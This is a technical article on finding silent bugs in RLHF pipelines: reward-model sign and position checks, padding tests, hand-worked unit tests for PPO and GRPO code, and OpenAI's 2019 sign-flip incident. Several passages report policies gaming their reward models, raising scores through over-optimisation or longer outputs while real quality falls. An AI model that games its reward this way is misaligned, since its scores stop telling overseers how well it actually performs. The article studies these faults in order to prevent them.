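# Diagnostics and Sanity Checks for Silent Errors in RLHF Training Runs

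## What an RLHF run computes and why its errors can be silent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards what people prefer when nobody can write the preference down as a formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to story continuation and summarisation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Engineers now usually start by fine-tuning a pretrained model on human-written examples. They then show people competing responses, record which one they prefer, and use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, called the "policy", so that its responses score higher.

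That last stage is a long loop of generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy, and a fault in it often doesn't stop the run. The job can finish with plausible training curves even though the policy has learned something its engineers did not intend. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that leads to wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. In an RLHF run, a silent error is a fault in code, data or configuration that changes what the policy learns without stopping the run or raising an error.

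### One batch through the loop

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline for summarising Reddit posts and published their settings, so their run is convenient to follow. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the reinforcement learning algorithm the pipeline uses.

The loop starts with 512 posts. The policy writes a summary of each post, using at most 53 tokens (words or pieces of words). The code stores each token with its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the policy gave that token based on the tokens before it. A response stored this way is called a rollout. The reward model then scores each summary at its end-of-sequence (EOS) token, a special token the policy produces to end the summary. One summary in the published logs scored 4.50.

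Left to chase that score alone, the policy would drift into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the score means little. So the code also runs each response through the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and charges the policy for moving away from it. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the total reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

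Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the policy, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model (0.05 in the Reddit run). Averaged over responses sampled from the policy, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. This gives the shorthand R = r − β·KL.

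A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the penalty splits into one term per token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) has an example with three tokens. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690, and the policy, after an update, −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. The differences are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, which add up to 0.261. With β at 0.1 and a score of 0.4, the total reward is 0.4 − 0.026, or about 0.374. (Single terms can be negative. A true KL divergence cannot.)

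PPO updates every token, yet the score arrives once per response. The code therefore builds a reward Rₜ for each token t: the penalty term alone for most tokens, the penalty term plus the score for the last. A value model, a second network trained alongside the policy, predicts at each token the reward still to come, Vₜ. The advantage Aₜ, which measures how much better things went than predicted, follows from

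δₜ = Rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

A discount γ below 1 would shrink later rewards. RLHF practitioners set it to 1 because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, they are optimising the whole response. The factor λ, which is 0.95 in the Reddit run, controls the trade-off between noise and reliance on the value model's estimates. The code then usually "whitens" the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

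Now the policy changes. For each token the code computes the probability ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where π_old is the policy as it stood when it wrote the response. The loss to minimise is

L = − mean over response tokens of min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aₜ )

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that without a limit, maximising ρₜAₜ would produce an excessively large update. If a token has an advantage of +1 and its ratio has reached 1.5, the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms is 1.2, a constant, so the token contributes no gradient to the policy loss. If the advantage is −1 at the same ratio, the minimum is the unclipped term, −1.5, and minimising the loss still lowers the token's probability. The value model has its own loss, the squared error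 of its predictions.

Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of responses, then discarded it and sampled a new one from the updated policy. A million responses took about 1,950 of these rounds. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, explains that within a round the code must hold some quantities fixed from the rollout (tokens, scores, old and reference log-probabilities, old value predictions) and recompute others at every step (the current log-probabilities and values). The old and current log-probabilities are stored in arrays of the same shape, so the code still runs without an error if a programmer passes one where the other belongs.

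### Two KL divergences, and GRPO

The logs of such a run contain two quantities called KL. The reference KL, which is used in the reward, compares the policy with the frozen reference model and measures total drift since the start of training. The update KL compares the policy before and after the updates on a single batch, so it starts from zero with every new batch. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, lists them as `objective/kl` and `policy/approxkl_avg` and warns that they are not the same. The reference KL is much larger. In one experiment Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to steer it towards 8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), while Hugging Face recorded an update KL of about 0.0004 early in a run of OpenAI's original code. Part of the gap arises because the reference KL usually sums over a response's tokens, while the update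 KL averages over them. The rest arises because small changes accumulate, and two thousand of them can move the policy far from the reference model.

Many newer runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to avoid training a value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline. In the form Lambert gives, each response's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that same advantage. The ratio and clipping are the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward. GRPO avoids the value model's bugs but introduces a new one. If all responses in a group score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage becomes zero divided by zero. Adding a small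 constant to the denominator avoids the invalid number, but every advantage in the group is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from those scores.

### Why nothing fails

Silent faults are common even in simpler kinds of training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in how three training frameworks handled five newly released models at Amazon. The work mainly covered ordinary next-token training on fixed conversations, where a falling loss at least shows that the model fits the tokens it receives, though not that those tokens are the right ones.

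The policy loss in RLHF does not measure performance. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, the chapter on policy optimisation, states that "The loss function means nothing." The policy-gradient loss exists only to produce a gradient. That gradient shows how to improve performance only at the current weights and on data that those weights generated, so the link between loss and performance is gone after one step of descent. When advantages are whitened, they average zero, and every probability ratio starts at one. If all tokens count equally, the first loss value on each batch is therefore zero, however good or bad the policy is. The PPO Trainer documentation nonetheless describes its policy loss as indicating how well the policy is performing, and an engineer who reads the curve that way will mistake noise for evidence that training is going well.

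The training data also provide no fixed reference, because the policy generates them, so an error in one update affects the responses in the next batch. Advantages measure a response's reward relative to the value model's prediction or to the rewards of other responses in its group. A batch of uniformly poor responses therefore yields much the same spread of positive and negative advantages as a batch of good ones.

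The reward curve can mislead because an optimiser will make progress on whatever number it receives. When a code change at OpenAI flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, training ran smoothly but pushed the model towards the text the reward model scored lowest. The curve can also mislead without a bug, through over-optimisation, in which the score rises while real quality falls. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a one-billion-parameter model, the total reward R ended higher than in their sister runs, but a GPT-3.5 judge preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The reference KL in these two runs was around 50 and 85.

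The best measurement of how many faults learning curves miss comes from outside language models. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) trained PPO on four simulated control tasks and corrupted the observations, actions, rewards or episode endings that passed between simulator and trainer. Unless every value was wrong, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and a comparison with ten clean runs caught at most 21%. Ordinary randomness explains the low detection rates. On Pendulum, a task of swinging up a pole, one corrupted value moved the final return by a median of 15 points, while changing the random seed moved it by a standard deviation of 11. When Gou and Lu zeroed every reward, the logged return was 0, the best possible result on that task, but the policies' true returns were between −1196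 and −1639.

Of the 728 corrupted runs that passed both curve checks, 723 produced policies within three standard deviations of the clean ones, so most of these faults made the experiment's record unreliable but left the policy about as good. This may not hold in RLHF. Gou and Lu's tasks reward the policy at every step, and they doubt that the finding carries over to sparse rewards, such as RLHF's single score per response.

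Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, are more hopeful about the curves. They injected 16 types of fault into reinforcement learning runs on arithmetic-style problems and built a detector that uses logged quantities such as reward, KL and response length. It identified the fault type with an average F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 86% for blatant faults and 42% for subtle ones. Even 42% probably overstates how well the method would identify silent errors, because the benchmark included only runs in which a verifier had confirmed the expected trace in the logs, which excluded faults that left no trace.

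### The classes of bug

Several of Zhang and colleagues' fault types, such as "KL explosion" and "entropy collapse", are symptoms that different mistakes can produce. Sorting by cause is more useful for finding a bug. Lambert's course lists five common silent bugs: prompt tokens in the loss, a reward at the wrong position, stale log-probabilities, GRPO groups with identical scores, and losses computed on padding (the filler that brings responses to equal length). Adding cases from the other sources and sorting them all by cause gives eight classes.

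- Sign and ordering: the code adds the KL penalty to the score where it should subtract it. Hugging Face's worked example prints the formula with exactly this plus sign.
- Position and masking: the code puts the score at the last slot of a padded array and not at the last token the policy wrote, or the completion mask, which marks the tokens that count in the loss, lets prompt tokens through.
- Mismatched log-probabilities: the policy samples at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that sharpens its choices), but the training code forgets to apply the same temperature when it recomputes the probabilities.
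- Stale or wrongly synchronised weights: the GPUs that generate text go on using old weights because a transfer from the training GPUs failed. Some systems accept a lag of a few steps for speed, so the error is a lag that nobody chose.
- Loss arithmetic and aggregation: the code averages per-token losses within each response when the engineer meant to average over all tokens in the batch.
- Optimiser settings: a constant copied from one library means something different in another.
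- Data and prompt format: the same token serves as EOS and as padding, so fine-tuning masks it out and the model never learns to stop.
- A reward that the code computes correctly but that measures the wrong thing: the labellers' choices reflect a shortcut, and the reward model learns the shortcut.

The method used to aggregate per-token losses changes both the total loss and how much each token counts. Lambert takes a response of five tokens and one of ten, with a loss of 1 on every token except the last, which has 10. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 2.35. Averaging over all fifteen tokens gives 2.2, and dividing each response's total by a fixed length of ten before averaging gives 1.65. All three methods are legitimate, and papers recommend each of them. But under the first, a token in the short response carries twice the weight of a token in the long one, which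 can push the policy towards a different response length.

Two optimiser implementations can also behave differently without either having a bug. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each step by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, epsilon. PyTorch and TensorFlow put epsilon at different points in the formula, so the same setting of 0.00001 acts as a much smaller number early in a PyTorch run and makes the first steps larger. When Hugging Face replayed OpenAI's recorded data, it measured an update KL of 0.0024 with PyTorch's version and 0.00037 with TensorFlow's.

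The code also had no bug when Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 human comparisons. The resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Their labellers preferred these summaries even to the human-written references. Copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers working quickly had probably rewarded copying.

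## Checking the reward model's sign, ordering and scoring position

The reward model comes first because an engineer can test it on fixed inputs with known answers before reinforcement learning starts. All the tests below should call the trainer's scoring function, with the same prompt template, tokeniser, padding and post-processing. A separate evaluation script can pass even when the trainer negates the reward model's output or reads it at the wrong token.

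### The sign of the score

The first test measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred, using human comparisons held out from its training. On Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues report accuracies of 0.628, 0.669 and 0.689 for reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. People also disagree about which summaries are better, so even a sound reward model can score well below 1. When Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four summaries, two labellers made the same choice 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

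A flipped sign turns an accuracy of *a* into 1 − *a*, so the 1B model would score 0.372 instead of 0.628. The standard error of an accuracy near one half is √(0.25/n), or about 0.035 for 200 pairs, so both scores are about 3.6 standard errors from chance. A 1B model with the correct sign would score below one half about once in 10,000 tests with 200 pairs, and roughly 3% of the time with 50 pairs. The expected accuracy is three standard errors from chance with 138 pairs for the 1B model and 63 for the 6.9B model.

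The choice of test pairs also matters. The validation data came in numbered labelling batches, and the 1B model scored 0.508 on batch 11 but 0.771 on batch 13. With its sign flipped, it would score 0.492 on batch 11, and telling either score from chance would take about 35,000 pairs. Pairs that labellers felt sure about make a better test. The 6.9B model scored 0.765 at confidence 9 and 0.581 at confidence 6. It also scored 0.795 at confidence 1, which puzzled Huang and colleagues. Their table has no row for confidence 5, so the scale may run from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. If so, pairs at both ends are good test data.

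The labels should come from the people whose preferences the model learned. Huang and colleagues also compared their reward models with GPT-3.5's choices, and the 1B model agreed with it only about 40% of the time. An engineer who used GPT-3.5 as the answer key would have diagnosed a flipped sign in a model whose sign was right. (The larger models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time.)

Human comparisons don't test the KL penalty, so its sign needs a separate check. When the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, the total reward should be lower than the reward model's score.

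### OpenAI's sign flip of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone when a refactor (a rewrite of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. They write that reversing only the reward would normally have produced gibberish. Because the bug reversed the KL penalty too, the model learned to produce negative text that stayed close to natural language.

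The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller stop a run that had gone wrong, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the production line.

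Negating r − β·KL gives −r + β·KL, which rewards the policy for drifting away from the reference model and should end in gibberish. The output was fluent, so the optimiser was presumably maximising −r − β·KL. A bug could produce this by negating the whole reward and also the KL penalty inside it, which would flip the penalty's sign twice and leave it unchanged. This is a reconstruction, since the paper doesn't include the faulty code.

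The four possible combinations of signs produce different patterns in the logs. In the last column of the table, the code logs each quantity with the sign it has in the objective, and KL as the amount subtracted.

| Objective | What it trains | Log taken before the flip | Log taken after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − β·KL (correct) | High-scoring text near the reference model | Score rises; KL rises, then levels off | The same |
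| −r − β·KL (the 2019 outcome) | Fluent text with the lowest scores | Score falls; KL rises, then levels off | Score rises; KL rises, then levels off |
| r + β·KL | High scores at first, then drift for its own sake | Score rises at first; KL keeps growing | Score rises at first; KL is negative and growing in size |
| −r + β·KL | Low-scoring text that decays into gibberish | Score falls; KL keeps growing | Score rises; KL is negative and growing in size |

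The 2019 bug looks the same as a healthy run in a log taken after the sign flip. An easy fix is to log both the reward model's raw output and the number that enters the advantage calculation, and to run the sign test on each. Testing only the raw output would miss a flip that happens later in the code.

### Ordering obvious pairs

Most held-out comparisons are between responses of similar quality, and a reward model that ranks 63% of them correctly could still get an obvious one wrong. Hand-made pairs with a clear winner test for this. Twelve pairs are enough, because a model that scored responses at random would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of ranking them all correctly.

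The first check is whether the reward model scores a good answer above gibberish. If it doesn't, the sign may be flipped, or the checkpoint may have loaded without its reward head, the final layer that turns the network's output into a score. That layer starts with random weights, so the model still returns numbers if the trained weights fail to load. The second check compares the good answer with the same answer cut off mid-sentence, which tests whether the end of the response reaches the model.

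The third kind of pair compares the good answer with a good answer to a different prompt. A reward model should take the prompt and response as input in one sequence. If a template or truncation bug drops the prompt, the gibberish pair still passes, but a given response gets the same score under every prompt. Because one answer may be better written than the other, scoring both answers under both prompts makes the test fairer. The two matched scores should add up to more than the two mismatched ones.

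Strong reward models usually reject off-topic answers, so a failure on such pairs points to a bug more than to a weak model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four. In its "Focus" category, the wrong answers are responses to a version of the prompt that a language model has slightly altered. All 21 leading models listed in the paper scored above 80% on this category, compared with 25% for guessing. The top model scored 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

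The reward gaps between responses can be wide. In an example published by Huang and colleagues, a 6.9B reward model scored three responses to a post by someone who had fallen for a friend. It gave 2.87 to the PPO model's summary, −1.66 to the human-written one and −6.72 to the rambling, repetitive output of a model without fine-tuning. With the sign flipped, the rambling output would score highest.

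### Reading the score at the right token

A reward model of this kind produces a number at every token, but its training loss used only the number at the EOS token, so the others are meaningless. Huang and colleagues print the values for a summary that begins "Been with GF for 15" and ends "leave me alone?". The first six values lie between −4.47 and −7.04. The last words, "leave", "me" and "alone", get −4.63, −3.93 and −1.83, the question mark gets 0.24, and the EOS token gets 0.65, which is the summary's score.

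Reading the score far from the end would therefore lower the average by several points, and someone would probably notice. An off-by-one error is harder to notice because 0.24 is a plausible score. This error can happen when the tokeniser uses the same token for padding and EOS. The code finds the scoring position by looking for the first padding token in the response and stepping back one, so it matches the EOS token itself and reads the score at the question mark.

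Printing the token at the scoring position for a few dozen responses of different lengths shows whether the position is right. It should be the same position used in reward-model training, which is not EOS in every codebase. OpenAI's 2019 code, as Huang and colleagues describe it in their Hugging Face reproduction, took the score at the last token of a fixed-length response. Its later summarisation code took the score at the token just before EOS. Either position works as long as training and scoring both use it.

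Responses that hit the length limit without an EOS token have no valid score. The usual fix is to replace the reward model's output with a constant −1. Ziegler and colleagues earlier did the same for story continuations that had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. The constant gives every response a defined reward and trains the policy to finish within the limit.

But a score of −1 penalizes an unfinished response only if finished responses usually score higher. In the example about the friend, the human summary scored −1.66 and the fine-tuned model's −3.42, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than either. The scores of the 6.9B reward models had a standard deviation of about 1.9 on validation data. If finished summaries' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and that standard deviation, about 30% of them fall below −1. The check is to count the share of finished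 responses that score below −1 before the run, and to lower the constant if that share is large.

### Padding, normalisation and calibration

Batches need padding, and the side it goes on differs between stages. Huang and colleagues padded on the right to train the reward model but padded prompts on the left during PPO, because generation continues from the last token. Code written for one side can fail silently on the other. The change *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* corrected such a fault in Hugging Face's transformers library. The old code located the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one. With three padding tokens followed by five real ones, that gives position 4 (counting from 0), which holds the second real token, when the last is at position 7. The model then returned wrong scores without an error. An earlier change,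 *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, had already corrected the calculation across much of the library.

Scoring the same responses with left padding, with right padding, and individually without padding tests for this. Small differences are normal. Huang and colleagues found that switching sides changed the 6.9B model's average score by −0.00054, which they consider negligible. Individual scores can change more, because positive and negative differences cancel in the average and because bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can only represent values about 0.03 apart between 4 and 8. A sensible tolerance is therefore about 0.001 for the average and a few hundredths for any one response. In the example above, reading one token early changed the score by 0.41, well outside that range.

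Larger differences have several possible causes. One is that the position indices, which mark each token's place in the sequence, wrongly count the padding. Another is numerical precision. In *batched predictions with padding through the model don't seem to work correctly*, a discussion thread about the reward model ArmoRM, a user got very different scores with and without padding, although the padding mask was right, and traced the problem to compressing the model to 8-bit integers. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes scores that changed with batching, and also a tokeniser that cut off the last tokens of the sequence, where the score is read. A quick test for the batching fault is to pass the same response five times in one batch and check that all five scores agree.

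Normalisation puts scores on a known scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the starting model. The code measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the raw scores and then applies

score = g·r + b, with g = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ

The 1B model's validation scores had a mean of 2.114 and a standard deviation of 1.657. Normalising with these values gives g = 0.60 and b = −1.28, so a raw score of 4.50 becomes 1.44. Huang and colleagues applied only a shift, chosen so that human-written summaries average zero. Either method can be checked by drawing fresh responses from the same source and recomputing the statistics. With 1,000 responses and a standard deviation of 1, the mean should fall within about 0.06 of zero.

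An error in the constant b shifts the scores of all finished responses equally. The shift mostly cancels when the code subtracts averages, but it changes how those scores compare with the fixed −1. An error in g changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. If the trainer loads the reward model without its gain, so that scores have a spread of 1.657 instead of the planned 1, a β of 0.05 acts like one of 0.03.

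In GRPO the gain cancels because the code divides by each group's standard deviation. This division can also cancel a change to the reward that the engineers intended. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used GRPO to train judges, which are language models that read two responses and name the better one. A correct verdict received a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 1 if the judge was reliably right with the responses in either order. Within a group, either every correct verdict got the bonus or none did. The bonus therefore only doubled the group's rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removed the doubling. The bonus changed the raw reward statistics but had practically no effect on training.

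A calibration check compares the size of score differences with how often the model is right. Reward models of this type learn to predict that people prefer the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is its score minus the other's. The model should be right on 73% of pairs whose scores differ by 1 and 88% of pairs whose scores differ by 2. The check sorts held-out pairs into bins by the size of the difference and plots each bin's accuracy against the formula. If the sign is flipped, accuracy falls below 50% as the difference grows. Reading the score at a meaningless position should flatten the curve. The plot needs raw scores, because multiplying the scores by a gain of 0.60 shrinks a difference of 2 to 1.2 and makes a well-calibrated model look underconfident.

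Even a good model won't match the curve exactly. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the difference but that calibration was imperfect, probably because the validation pairs came from a much wider mix of models than the training pairs. Calibration is also not a substitute for accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compared reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the two rankings differed.

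### Faults that correct ordering hides

A reward model can pass all these tests and still reward length. A preference for longer text helps it rank the truncated pair correctly and does not hurt its accuracy on the others. The test set therefore needs pairs in which the shorter response is better, such as a direct answer and the same answer padded with repetition. Computing the correlation between score and length over ordinary responses also helps.

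The correlation between score and response length can also expose bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a growing share of the training pairs. The average score margin between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy did not change in step with the margin, so both are worth tracking. The correlation with length rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that point the labels carry no information, yet the reward model still ordered responses partly by length.

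Reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's bias toward longer outputs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an account of training reasoning models, a run with a 7B reward model raised its scores largely by producing longer outputs, while output length stayed much more stable with a 72B reward model. The 2026 training recipe *Rufus-Air* added a penalty that grows linearly with length, even though its reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is among the top models on RewardBench 2.

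### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

An accuracy test can easily tell 0.63 from 0.37. Engineers also use accuracy to choose between working reward models, but the evidence for that use is much weaker. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among top models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with RLHF results.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict downstream performance better, and it does for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The researchers also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some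 of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results, and advise copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, whereas PPO trains it towards whatever scores well, including text that the reward model scores wrongly. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but two of them soon led to worse policies under PPO.

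Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. The time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. In experiments with a 2.8B policy, a reward model built to have perfect accuracy but compressed scores improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on benchmark-style pairs, though including the perfectly accurate model helped to make the second figure negative.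 Accuracy still mattered later in training, since inaccurate reward models are more prone to over-optimisation.

This result suggests another test before the run, which is to sample perhaps ten responses per prompt from the starting policy, normalise their reward scores, and compute the variance within each prompt. The result applies only to that policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give nearly equal scores to another's.

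Some ranking errors may even help. An output gains probability in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a common, mediocre response can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, simulated a policy with one output worth 1, a likelier one worth 0.8 and the rest worth −1. The policy settled on the 0.8 output and stalled. When they wrongly scored that output at −1, the policy went straight to the best one. They then trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tested a modified accuracy that doesn't count a misranking when the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since such responses gain no probability. It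 usually predicted improvement better, though still not well.

The latest results are similar. Raychev and colleagues compared creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the policies trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched settings. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. A learned judge also supplied the final ratings, and a smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

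In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), however, the more accurate of two reward models trained the better search agent. With it, 40% of the agent's runs earned one of the top three grades out of seven, about ten percentage points more than with the weaker reward model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits Malik and colleagues' finding that differences in accuracy matter most among low-accuracy reward models. For choosing among reward models that pass the tests above, a short trial run with the intended policy is a better guide than the benchmark ranking, provided something other than the reward model judges the results.

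## Testing the training code against known answers and a reference implementation

After the reward model passes its tests, the next thing to check is the code that turns its scores into updates. A known-answer test runs this code on fixed inputs and compares the outputs with values known to be correct. The smallest tests use three tokens and can be worked out on a calculator, while the largest compare whole training runs. It makes sense to start with the small tests because they take seconds and a failure points to one function, whereas a wrong result from a whole run gives little clue to the cause.

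### Unit tests worked by hand

The first function to test computes log-probabilities. A language model's output at each position is its prediction for the next token, so the code has to pair each output with the token that follows. Lambert's version drops the last output and the first token, then pairs the rest in order. The test can replace the model with a stub that returns fixed probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, the prompt is A, and the response is B followed by C.

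| Text so far | Probability of A next | Probability of B next | Probability of C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A B C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The response has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so its log-probability is −1.05. Code that omits the shift looks up B in the second row and C in the third, and returns log(0.3 × 0.1) = −3.51. The completion mask needs the same shift, so 0, 1, 1 should lose its first entry. If the code drops the last entry instead, only C counts and the result is −0.69. A stub that gave every token a probability of one third would hide the missing shift in the lookup, so test inputs should not be symmetric.

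Another input is useful for checking numerical precision. If a vocabulary has two tokens with raw outputs (logits) of 0 and −200, the second token's log-probability is −200. Code that computes the probability first and then takes its logarithm returns minus infinity, because e^−200 rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Lambert advises computing the log-probability directly with PyTorch's `log_softmax`.

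The loss mask needs its own assertions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists several for models that use tools. The mask should have as many entries as there are tokens, which catches a mismatch between tokeniser and template. Every entry should be 0 or 1, and at least one should be 1. Entries for user text and tool output should all be 0, because a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them. Verma also recommends decoding one example and reading it with the mask overlaid, which takes about thirty seconds.

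The mask must sum to more than zero because of a bug that Verma describes in supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, can compute the loss only on the assistant's words, which it finds using markers in the chat template. The Qwen3.5 template has no such markers. Some versions of TRL then raise an error, but others return a mask of all zeros, and the run continues while the model learns nothing. The Qwen team rejected requests to add the markers, so users have to patch the template themselves.

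A common safeguard makes this bug harder to see. Dividing a loss by the sum of an all-zero mask gives 0/0, and someone would probably notice the resulting NaN. Lambert recommends replacing any denominator below 1 with 1, since a response that ends immediately can legitimately have an empty mask. A batch with an all-zero mask then has a loss of exactly zero and no gradient. A constant zero would look odd in supervised training, but a PPO policy loss starts each batch near zero anyway. The assertion `completion_mask.sum() > 0` should therefore run before the division, on the whole batch rather than on each response. It misses a mask of all ones, but comparing the sum with the number of tokens the policy generated catches both errors.

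For the advantages, take three response tokens with value predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a score of 1 at the end, no KL penalty, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. Working backwards from the last token:

δ₃ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so A₃ = 0.2

δ₂ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so A₂ = 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.39

δ₁ = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so A₁ = 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.4705

Adding two padding slots with an absurd value prediction, such as 50, should change none of these answers. Code that mistakenly reads the value after the last real token would return 50.2 for A₃. Setting λ to 1 gives a second set of answers that can be checked without recursion, since each advantage is then the remaining reward minus the value prediction. These advantages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The same example can test whitening. Lambert's code takes the mean over response tokens only, which is 0.354 for the first set of answers. If the padding slots are included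 as zeros, the mean falls to 0.212.

The clipped loss has four cases to test. The formula takes the smaller of two terms, but code that minimises a loss negates both terms and must therefore take the larger. The last column shows what happens if the code takes the minimum instead. The gradient is with respect to the token's log-probability, and ε is 0.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | Correct loss | Correct gradient | Loss with the minimum |
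|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the minimum, the first case has a gradient, so nothing stops the token's probability from rising too far. The second and third cases have no gradient, so the policy cannot undo a step in the wrong direction. Both versions give the same loss at a ratio of 1, so a test that uses only responses freshly sampled from the current policy would miss the bug.

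The value loss in Lambert's code similarly limits how far a prediction can move from its value at rollout. It computes half the squared error for both the limited and unlimited predictions, then takes the larger. If the limit is 0.2, the old prediction is 0.5, the new one is 0.9 and the target is 1.0, the limited prediction is 0.7 and the loss is 0.045. Code that takes the smaller error by mistake returns 0.005.

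Tests should compare gradients as well as losses. Lambert's code treats advantages and value targets as constants when it computes gradients. Omitting this step leaves the loss unchanged but can send unintended gradients into the value model.

### Loss aggregation and array shapes

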